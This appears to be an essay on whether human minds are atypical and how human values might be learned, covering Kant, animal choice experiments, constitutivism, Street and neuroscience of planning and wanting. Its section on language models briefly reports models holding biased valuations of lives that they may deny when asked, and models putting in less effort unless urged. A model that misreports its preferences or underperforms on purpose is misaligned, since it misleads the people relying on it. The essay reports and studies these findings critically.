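Muehlhauser's claim in 2011 was about the agents that will actually exist. Humans will be a tiny minority of them only if intelligent life lasts and the later agents are numerous and count as rational and moral. Roughly 100 billion people have been born. If 10 trillion artificial agents follow them, humans will make up about 1 per cent of the total. But if those agents are mostly copies of human minds running on computers, human psychology will describe the majority quite well. If humans destroy themselves first, as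 Muehlhauser allowed they might, they may be nearly all the moral agents this part of the universe ever had.

### Laws for every rational being

Neither claim would matter if a theory of morality only had to cover humans. The best-known argument that it has to cover more is Immanuel Kant's. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. He inferred that the basis of the command cannot lie in human nature, and that moral philosophy should borrow nothing from anthropology, the study of what humans are like. He took the idea of other rational beings fairly seriously, and had speculated in print about the inhabitants of other planets thirty years earlier.

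Kant thought facts about humans had some use in ethics, since people need experience to recognise when a moral law applies and to get themselves to follow it. He also thought the word "ought" fits only beings who might be tempted to do otherwise. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would follow the law without experiencing it as a command. So on his view, human nature helps explain why morality feels like a constraint, but it doesn't explain why lying is wrong.

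If the command not to lie binds every rational being, its basis can't be something that only humans have. But someone who thinks morality rests on human sympathy can instead conclude that morality doesn't bind every rational being. Kant therefore needed a separate argument that it does.

Frege raised a similar question about logic in *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). He imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. A follower of psychologism could only report that one set of laws holds for them and another for us. Frege said he would call their thinking a previously unknown kind of madness.

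Frege seems right about beings who regularly infer false conclusions from true premises, because they fail his standard of truth and their bridges would fall down. His view is harder to defend for beings whose preferences differ from ours. Suppose visitors from another planet have discussed Allais's gambles for centuries and all choose Gambles 1 and 4. Their bridges stand and their arithmetic agrees with ours, so it is not obvious that they fail Frege's standard.

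### Evidence from other animals

Animals whose ancestors separated from ours long ago provide some evidence about how unusual humans are. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and birds lack the layered cortex that covers the human brain. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which the jays prefer. After four hours, the jays searched for the worms. After about five days, jays that had learned that worms go bad searched for the peanuts instead. They apparently remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Jays and humans seem to have developed a similar ability despite having quite different brains.

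Octopuses, which are more distant relatives, can solve puzzles and recognise individual people. But more than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can carry out some movements with little guidance from the central brain. Decision theory assigns one set of preferences to each agent, so it may not fit an octopus as well as it fits a person.

Several experiments have tested whether nonhuman organisms obey the axioms of rational choice. Thomas Waite reported in 2001 that gray jays preferred one raisin a short way down a tunnel to two raisins further in, and two raisins to three that were further in still. But they did not prefer the one raisin to the three, so their preferences were not transitive. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered food to slime moulds, single cells with no neurons. The slime moulds ranked the options transitively, but adding a third, worse option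 made them more likely to pick one of the original two over the other.

This resembles the effect that Louie and colleagues attributed to neurons, in which an unwanted biscuit changes the choice between chocolate and crisps. If a creature without a brain does something similar, then judging options by comparing them may be widespread rather than a quirk of human brains. The result also suggests that studying neurons may be the wrong way to explain this way of judging.

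The evidence on morality is much thinner. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal found in 2003 that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape, and many people took this as evidence of a sense of fairness. But in 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind on many species and found no evidence that the animals objected to inequality. The capuchins might have been disappointed not to get the grape.

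Charles Darwin thought another species could have a very different conscience. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871), unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has observed creatures with both the social life of bees and the intelligence to reflect on it.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

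Until recently, researchers had no minds to test except those that had evolved. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, may be an exception, although it is disputed whether they have minds. Developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then train them further to give helpful answers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether such models have preferences that a utility function could describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

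To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that a model's valuation of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If the average utilities of x and y are μ(x) and μ(y), and their variances are σ²(x) and σ²(y), the chance that the model picks x is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

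In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes showed a circular preference, compared with the quarter expected if a model tossed a coin for every answer. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had assigned the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

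Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) disputes this finding. Models rated lives in the same countries more uniformly on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy of countries reappeared when the midpoint was removed. Mazeika said in an online discussion that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality.

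A slight lean that appears only when a model can't answer "equal" is weak evidence that it values some people a tenth as much as others. Forced choices are a standard method in economics, but they make even someone who is indifferent pick something.

Later studies mostly confirm that the models' choices are fairly consistent, though how consistent depends on the question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that economic choices were almost perfectly transitive. The axiom the models broke most was the one the slime moulds had broken, which says that adding an option should not change how someone chooses between the others. Answers to moral questions were less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports a test of five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single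 ranking of moral principles, and no model's answers did so on all 12.

Mazeika and colleagues treated inconsistencies in a language model's preferences as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubted this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people. For the people, the model had to decide whom a runaway car should hit. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

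Chawla and colleagues compare this to a majority vote that is circular even though every voter is consistent. A language model has learned from the writing of millions of people who disagree, so perhaps each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model's answers required. The estimate could be fractional when some rankings were used only rarely.

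| | Moral dilemmas | Which isotope has the longer half-life? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| People | 2.6 | – |

The comparison with a vote fits the moral column, but it is harder to apply to the other one, because the millions of authors who disagree about whom to save do not hold rival values about half-lives. If it takes four rankings to describe a model's answers about isotopes, the model may just be guessing in several different ways, and it could be doing the same when it ranks people.

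Their statistical test also doesn't match Mazeika's model. The test requires that a model that prefers A to B and B to C choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. This follows if every option has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues allowed the amount to differ. Suppose a model's valuation of A varies widely while its valuations of B and C stay fixed. It might choose B over C nearly always, A over B 52 per cent of the time and A over C 54 per cent. These choices fail the test even though a single ranking produced them. An actual cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger evidence because no single ranking with independent noise of this kind could produce it.

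Saying which outcome is better is also different from acting on the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. More capable models had fewer circular preferences about which questions to answer. For office tasks, this trend largely disappeared after the researchers excluded models that tended to pick an option based on its position. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, like inventing metaphors.

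Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' rankings of outcomes motivate them. The utilities they fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays and other pieces for a competition, and told them that the sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the models were urged to make an effort, judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work. A utility function can therefore describe a model's answers well without describing anything the model works towards.

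### A poor sample of possible minds

These findings don't show that minds in general converge on consistent preferences, or on human ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another more closely, and suspected that this was because the models were trained on much of the same text. If so, their similarity is not independent evidence of convergence. GPT-4o also discounted future money in a way typical of humans, but it could have learned this from human writing. It would be far more surprising if a model trained on nothing made by humans did the same.

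Wang and colleagues argue that the developers' aims do not easily explain some preferences, such as the dislike of tedium, since customers want help with tedious work. But complaints about boring work are common in human writing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their models with versions that had only been through the first stage of training. They also had no human subjects for comparison.

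Animals are a better sample in one respect, since octopuses didn't learn puzzle-solving from us. But natural selection shaped them all, and they need food and can die. We can learn little from either group about the minds farthest from ours on Yudkowsky's map. Researchers have found some ways of choosing that are not unique to humans, but they have no good estimate of how typical humans are.

### Does acting bring moral commitments with it?

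Kant's successors have tried to show that differences between minds do not matter to morality, because any being that acts for reasons already has moral commitments. Christine Korsgaard defended a version of this view, called constitutivism, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996).

Korsgaard begins with the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and she argues that they need some conception of who they are to answer. A teacher who would rather stay in bed gets up to mark essays because she is a teacher. She could give up that identity, so Korsgaard has to explain why it should count. Her answer is that the teacher needs some identity to have any reasons at all, simply because she is a reflective being. If the teacher treats anything as worth doing, she therefore has to value herself as such a being. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's humanity, though it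 would apply equally to a reflective Martian. Finally, Korsgaard argues that reasons are not private, so the teacher has to value the capacity to reflect in others too.

Philosophers have attacked the last step most. A selfish man might agree that his capacity to reflect matters to him and that other people's capacities matter to them, yet see no reason to care about theirs. If the whole argument works, it strongly supports doing metaethics without brain science, because anything capable of acting for reasons would have moral commitments, whatever its brain was made of.

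David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that the argument fails even if Korsgaard is right about what agency involves. He imagined a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks whatever aim or commitment is essential to agency. If someone is content to be a shmagent, it is no use telling them they don't count as an agent. Similarly, a player who doesn't try to checkmate his opponent may not be playing chess, but he might be happy just moving the pieces around.

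Constitutivists reply that people cannot stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. They argue that anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is already acting as an agent by looking for a reason. Enoch answers that being unavoidable does not give agency any authority. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't avoid the game, but he can still ask why he should care about winning.

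The reply has some force for humans, who cannot choose to become shmagents, but it is less helpful for someone who wants a morality that binds all possible minds. A shmagent might never ask why it should be an agent, and it could still make plans, talk and do a great deal of harm. Yudkowsky complained about people who say that anything which doesn't work their way is by definition not a mind. Korsgaard has reasons for her definition, but shmagents could still exist under a narrower definition of agency.

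### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Street's alternative to realism, on which a creature's reasons depend on what it values, has strange consequences for creatures with unusual values. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and he will hate it when Tuesday comes.

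Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational, because the name of the day is no reason to prefer agony. But the man breaks none of Savage's postulates. We could try to exploit him with something like a money pump. On Monday he would accept $1 to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay $100 to move it back.

In a 2009 paper on this example, Street replied that people find him irrational partly because they picture an ordinary man with one odd gap in his concern. She says we have to imagine someone whose attitudes fit together perfectly, and who foresees what he will feel on Tuesday and still endorses his choice. He could, for instance, sign a contract on Monday that prevents him from moving the operation again. Such a being would be more like an alien than a confused neighbour. Street calls such beings ideally coherent eccentrics and holds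 that they make no mistake. She accepts the same about an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people above everything else. On her view, he has most reason to torture them, though the rest of us have every reason to stop him.

Many people will think this refutes her view. She can answer that their horror shows how much they value not torturing people, which she never denied. It is hard to see what else the two sides could appeal to. Parfit's confidence about Tuesdays and the feeling that Caligula must be missing something are both human intuitions.

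### What follows from being rare

Even if humans are rare among both possible and actual minds, studying them may still teach us about other minds. How much it teaches us depends more on whether the feature being studied varies between minds than on how many minds are human. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity from garden peas, a tiny minority of living things, and the rules applied to many other organisms because they pass on traits in much the same way. He couldn't have learned about lungs from peas, because peas don't have them. Similarly, human brains may be a good guide to how creatures learn from reward but a bad guide to what every mind finds disgusting.

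A rare case can also refute a general claim. One genuine human counterexample would refute motivational internalism, even if humans made up a billionth of all moral agents.

The premise that human minds are atypical also raises a problem for the axiomatic method it was meant to support. Savage's discomfort at circular preferences came from a human brain, as do philosophers' reactions to the Repugnant Conclusion and Newcomb's problem. Anyone who dismisses brain research because humans are atypical therefore has to explain why human intuitions about the axioms deserve more trust.

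One could reply that mathematicians have human brains too, and nobody thinks this makes their theorems doubtful. This answers the worry about the proofs, and the dealer's scheme perhaps answers it for transitivity. But the case for completeness and independence depends more on whether they seem reasonable to people.

Human atypicality could even be a reason to study the brain, in order to find out which intuitions reflect peculiarities of our species, just as an astronomer has more reason to examine her telescope if she learns that it is unlike all the others. This would depend largely on comparisons with other creatures, because a scan of one brain can't show what is peculiar to it. Finding that an intuition is peculiar to humans would not show that it is wrong, since humans may have noticed something that other minds miss.

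Finally, humans who want to know how to live cannot ignore facts about themselves just because minds like theirs are rare. A doctor whose patient has a rare blood group still needs to know about that group. People would need such facts even to apply a moral law that held for every rational being. "Do not cause pointless suffering" may bind Martians as well as people, but a Martian who wanted to obey it on Earth would have to learn what makes humans suffer. For Kant, facts of this kind only help people apply a law that has some other basis, whereas for Street, what humans value is part of what gives them reasons.

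## Must we study brains to find out what humans value?

If Street is right that a creature's reasons depend on what it values, the evidence about how humans should live is in human minds. The same is true if "good" refers to whatever satisfies human values, as some naturalists think. For a realist like Enoch, human values are at most an imperfect guide to facts that don't depend on them.

Even on Street's view, asking people what they value and watching what they choose might be enough. Muehlhauser suggested in 2012 that brain research might reveal something these methods miss.

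### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser started from the fact that people break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so no utility function fits their choices. He thought they might do so because three systems in the brain assign values to options and sometimes conflict. He took the three systems from a 2011 chapter by Peter Dayan, one of the scientists who had connected dopamine with prediction errors.

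The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and backing away from pain. In a 1986 experiment, chicks kept chasing food that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. The habit-based, or model-free, system stores a value for each act and adjusts it by the reward prediction error. The goal-directed, or model-based, system uses what a person knows about the world to predict where each act will lead.

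Suppose a woman's usual bakery closed down yesterday. Her habit-based system still gives a high value to turning left at the corner, because turning left has led to bread for years. Her goal-directed system can work out at once that she should turn right, towards the supermarket.

Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might regard only the goal-directed system's values as his own. The other two systems seemed to him to be approximations that evolved because planning every act would take too much computation. If the goal-directed system uses something like a utility function, then humans have a hidden one, which their choices would reveal if the other systems did not interfere. That would help with Yudkowsky's plan, coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The AI could extrapolate from the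 goal-directed system alone. Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew how the three systems combine, or whether the goal-directed one uses a coherent utility function at all.

Yudkowsky was wary of such a convenient answer, and worried that love and friendship might belong to the other two systems. One of Muehlhauser's readers added that natural selection had only ever acted on the three systems together. Fear of heights, for instance, might keep people away from cliff edges so reliably that their planning never had to account for the danger. Someone who discarded the fear as a crude reflex would then plan recklessly.

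### Telling plans from habits

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, found a way to separate habits from plans. They had 17 people play about 200 rounds of a two-step game. The first step is like choosing between a left and a right door. The left door leads to a green room 70 per cent of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and the right door does the reverse. Each room offers two options, either of which may pay money. The chances of a payment drift slowly, so players have reason to keep learning.

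Suppose a player chooses left, lands unexpectedly in the blue room and wins. Under the habit-based rule, she becomes more likely to choose left again because left led to a win. If she plans, she may switch to right instead. Say the win raises her estimate of the chance of winning in the blue room from 0.4 to 0.6, while her estimate for the green room stays at 0.5. Before the win, left had a value of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 and right had 0.43. Now left has 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right has 0.57, so she should choose right.

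| Last round | Habit-based rule | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, won | Repeat the door | Repeat the door |
| Unusual room, won | Repeat the door | Switch |
| Usual room, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual room, no win | Switch | Repeat the door |

The players used both habit and planning. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but this depended on whether they had reached the room by the usual route. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, and the median player's weights were 61 per cent for habit and 39 per cent for planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, later warned that in some versions of the task a habit-based strategy can look like planning. The two-system account nevertheless remained the prevailing theory, according to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum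 description length principle* (2024).

One of Muehlhauser's readers claimed to have made a similar division without reading the neuroscience. As far as this reader could tell, Dayan had inferred the three systems from behaviour and then mentioned some standard results about the brain. Daw and colleagues separated plans from habits in the two-step task by analysing choices, which supports this complaint.

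They also scanned the players' brains and found that the signal in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected both habit-based and planning-based values. It reflected planning more strongly in the players who planned more. On the standard account, this region should carry only the habit-based prediction error, so Daw and colleagues took the result as evidence against a separate habit-based learner. Muehlhauser could still extrapolate from the planning part of the mathematical model, but he could not identify that part by brain region alone.

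The task is also limited as evidence about values, because Daw and colleagues took for granted that the players wanted money and studied how they pursued it. Dai complained in 2011 that Muehlhauser's survey of brain research left out culture and deliberation, and the same complaint applies to this experiment. A few hundred small gambles can't show how someone comes to value honesty, or why she might change her mind about it after an argument.

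Good planning also doesn't guarantee goals that a person would endorse. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that addicted people often have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase, and that the obstacles change from day to day, all of which takes flexible planning. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports no significant difference between people with severe and mild alcohol problems in how much they planned in the two-step task.

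An extrapolation from the goal-directed system would therefore include some of the desires that Muehlhauser presumably wanted to exclude. He could reply that an addicted man would give up his desire for the drug after enough reflection. But then reflection determines which desires are excluded, and it matters much less which system they came from.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Robinson and Berridge are best known for a different distinction, between "wanting" and liking. "Wanting", in quotation marks, is their term for the pull that a reward exerts, especially when something reminds a person or animal of it. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward. Berridge's experiments on rats suggested that dopamine produces the pull and not the pleasure. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate voluntarily, but they licked their lips as much as healthy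 rats do when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, can be apathetic about milkshakes and still give them normal ratings for taste.

People can also "want" something without enjoying it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both buttons gave them salt water, and often insisted that they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people over-reactive to anything associated with the drug. Their "wanting" then grows even if their pleasure does not, and often despite a sincere desire to quit.

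*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) distinguishes wanting in the ordinary sense, a thought with a definite aim, from the dopamine-driven kind. So a man trying to give up cocaine may feel a strong dopamine-driven pull towards it, get little pleasure from it and want, in the ordinary sense, to quit. Which of these shows what he values?

The pull is the least plausible account of valuing, since it would imply that the cocaine users valued a dose they couldn't tell from salt water. Pleasure is more plausible, but a mother who wants her children to be safe after she dies values something that will never give her pleasure. A considered desire seems closest to what most people mean by valuing. It is also the easiest to learn about by asking people, although they sometimes misreport their desires, as the cocaine users misreported their choices.

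The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls thinks the conflict is unusual. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he holds that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that the exceptions often occur when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with dopamine. If he is right, people can usually ignore the distinction. But anyone who hopes to extrapolate human values has to handle the exceptions too.

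One of Muehlhauser's readers worried about building a world that people desire now but won't enjoy later. In his answer, Muehlhauser treated considered desire as the final standard: on reflection, he said, people would choose to redesign their minds so that they enjoyed getting what they wanted.

Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests a division of labour. An animal has to wait for hours to find out whether a food was nutritious, and by then it is hard to tell which act deserves the credit. Taste provides an immediate guess. In his model the prediction error becomes

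δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now),

where r is nutrition, V is the learned prediction of later reward, and φ is the guess based on taste. Because φ appears only as a difference, whatever the animal gains from it on tasting it loses again at digestion. Leaving V aside, three foods might work out as follows.

| | On tasting | At digestion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, no nutrition | 2 | −2 + 0 | 0 |
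| Fairly sweet, fairly nutritious | 1 | −1 + 1 | 1 |
| Bland, very nutritious | 0 | 0 + 2 | 2 |

Dayan concludes that when taste and nutrition disagree, nutrition should decide. That follows if the aim is survival, which he says is why animals care about nutrition. But many people drink diet lemonade because it is sweet and has no calories, and they are not mistaken about the lemonade. His model explains why liking exists, but people may value the pleasure for itself, whatever it evolved to do.

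### One policy, opposite goals

The attempts so far begin with some idea of what a person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could work out from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each act is for that person in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. The resulting policy π lists what the person would do in every situation. An observer who knows π completely still has to find the right pair of p and R among those that satisfy p(R) = π.

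Suppose a woman always takes soup rather than chips, and tea rather than coffee.

| | Reward under R | Reward under −R | Does she take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| Chips | 1 | −1 | No |
| Tea | 3 | −3 | Yes |
| Coffee | 0 | 0 | No |

She might have the values in R and always pick the higher reward, or have the values in −R and always pick the lower one, since −2 is lower than −1 and −3 is lower than 0. The same reversal works for any planner. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. She might also have no values, and a planner that produces soup and tea whatever the reward function. Or her only value might be to do what she does, with a reward of 1 for each act she performs and 0 for every other. One of Muehlhauser's readers had suggested a function of this last kind in 2012, as a way to give a utility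 function to anything that acts predictably.

All four hypotheses predict the same lunches, but the difference between them matters to a friend who collects lunch for her. The friend should bring soup if R is right and chips if −R is right. Watching her for longer won't help, because π already specifies what she does in every situation. Asking her won't help either, because speaking is also behaviour. If she consistently acted against her own interests, she would say that she preferred soup even though she preferred chips.

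When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Changing p and R to −p and −R adds only a few characters to the program, so the two hypotheses are about equally simple. The hypotheses that she has no values, or that she values only doing what she does, are among the simplest, because their programs need little more than a description of her behaviour.

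A sensible account of her is probably longer, since it has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that it is longer but didn't prove it. They also had to assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account had the shortest program. But the tie between R and −R doesn't depend on how long the sensible account is.

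Nobody believes the woman hates soup. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and they infer that people share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like and did not learn them from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative, and treat their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison seems slightly too strong, because what the woman wants for lunch is a fact about her. It fits better when her tendencies conflict and someone has to decide which of them count as mistakes.

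Savage's choices at lunch and later, for example, fit two accounts of what he valued. Perhaps he cared only about the prizes and their chances, and his first answer to Allais was a lapse. Or perhaps he also cared about certainty, and the ticket table led him to give up something he valued.

### Would looking inside break the tie?

Different programs can produce the same behaviour, so an observer might learn more by examining how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think she will lose. Suppose we can read the program she follows. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's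 behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she wants to flatter him.

But this works only if we know that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and neurons have no labels. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad identified the neurons that track value by comparing their firing with the monkeys' choices, so those recordings can't be used to decide between interpretations that fit the choices equally well. A neuron that fires fastest for the juice a monkey picks could represent how good the juice is or, in a monkey that always acts against its own interests, how bad it is. Appealing to natural selection doesn't help, because selection acts on behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

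We could break the tie with the modest assumption that if a signal makes an animal repeat whatever it has just done, the signal stands for something good from the animal's point of view. Brain research could then find the signal and rule out −R. The assumption is reasonable for a monkey drinking juice, but addictive drugs can drive such signals too, and many people would gladly lose the resulting urge to take more. To exclude those cases, we need a further assumption about which of a person's learned tendencies deserve respect. Recordings make such assumptions more useful by adding evidence we can apply them to, but they don't supply the assumptions.

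### Mathematics or cognitive science

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong member, had a similar doubt before Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. He compared coherent extrapolated volition to Leonardo da Vinci's sketch of a flying machine, which nobody could build as drawn. People could make progress by discovering the laws of flight, which for him meant decision theory, philosophy and mathematics, or by copying a bird in as much detail as possible, which meant studying the brain. He thought that if the mathematical path proved impossible, neuroscience would be the next best source of detailed knowledge about human values, provided people interpreted it correctly. He did not expect this to work, however much time anyone had, because nobody really knows how to learn about goals by looking at brains or behaviour.

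Another member was puzzled that Nesov wanted detailed knowledge of human values, since the AI was supposed to work out the details. Nesov replied that that proposal was far too vague to carry out. If the mathematical path succeeded, though, people might need to specify only a method for learning values, and the AI could study human brains itself. The mathematical path might then delay the study of brains but not make it unnecessary.

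Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, was more optimistic about studying minds. In 2017 he argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field needed more people trained in psychology and cognitive science, partly because nobody could define human values well enough to program them into an AI. He pointed out that philosophers have failed to define even a concept as simple as "man" without counterexamples, but people apply it easily, apparently using complicated statistical models they have learned. Machines can learn similar models from examples. Sotala thought moral concepts probably worked the same way, and that researchers should therefore find out how the brain computes moral judgements and build a system that learns to make them.

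His comparison with other concepts supports only part of this. Image-recognition programs learned to identify dogs from labelled photographs, and nobody had to scan the brains of people looking at dogs. A program could likewise learn from moral judgements people have already made. Knowing the underlying process would help more with new kinds of cases, where two programs that agree on every past judgement might disagree.

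Another forum member, citing Berker, objected that Sotala was using psychology to answer a philosophical question, since what people believe about morality shows little about what is good. Sotala accepted Berker's criticism of Greene but thought his own argument was different. He held that moral philosophers can test a theory only by whether people still find it convincing after hearing the objections, so they cannot avoid facts about what convinces people. A third member, who did not believe in moral truth, saw no reason to care about a consensus and wanted his own values to prevail. Sotala answered that an AI would still need psychology to work out what even one person values. That is a good answer to someone who thinks morality depends on human attitudes, but a moral realist can accept it and still deny that the AI would have learned what is right.

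### Forecasting one's own values

In *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics* (2017), Muehlhauser described his moral judgements as forecasts of what he would value if he learned many more facts and considered many more arguments.

To make the forecast concrete, he imagined that scientists had scanned his brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. They would make thousands of copies and run them at thousands of times the speed of his brain. The copies would study, have different experiences and argue with copies of people who disagreed with them. In the end they would advise him on what to value, and he would be free to refuse their advice. He didn't expect anything like this to happen. He also suggested forecasts he could check, such as how he would judge a particular case in two months' time.

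Muehlhauser treated his present intuitions as fallible evidence about those future values. A scientist who draws a curve through every measurement, including the faulty ones, usually predicts the next measurement badly. Similarly, a moral theory that fits all of a person's intuitions may fit some that result from disgust or upbringing. To look for such errors, Muehlhauser would ask how he might feel about a practice if he had been born in another century, or somewhere everyone already accepted it. He would also look at how people's values have changed as they learned more, though he warned that many other things had changed at the same time.

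The imaginary copies require a far more complete neuroscience than anyone has, but most of the practical advice does not, since it comes from research on forecasting, moral psychology, history and statistics. Brain research might help to identify errors by tracing what produces an intuition. But Muehlhauser's own example was a built-in disgust at spiders, which he considered an error because he did not endorse it on reflection.
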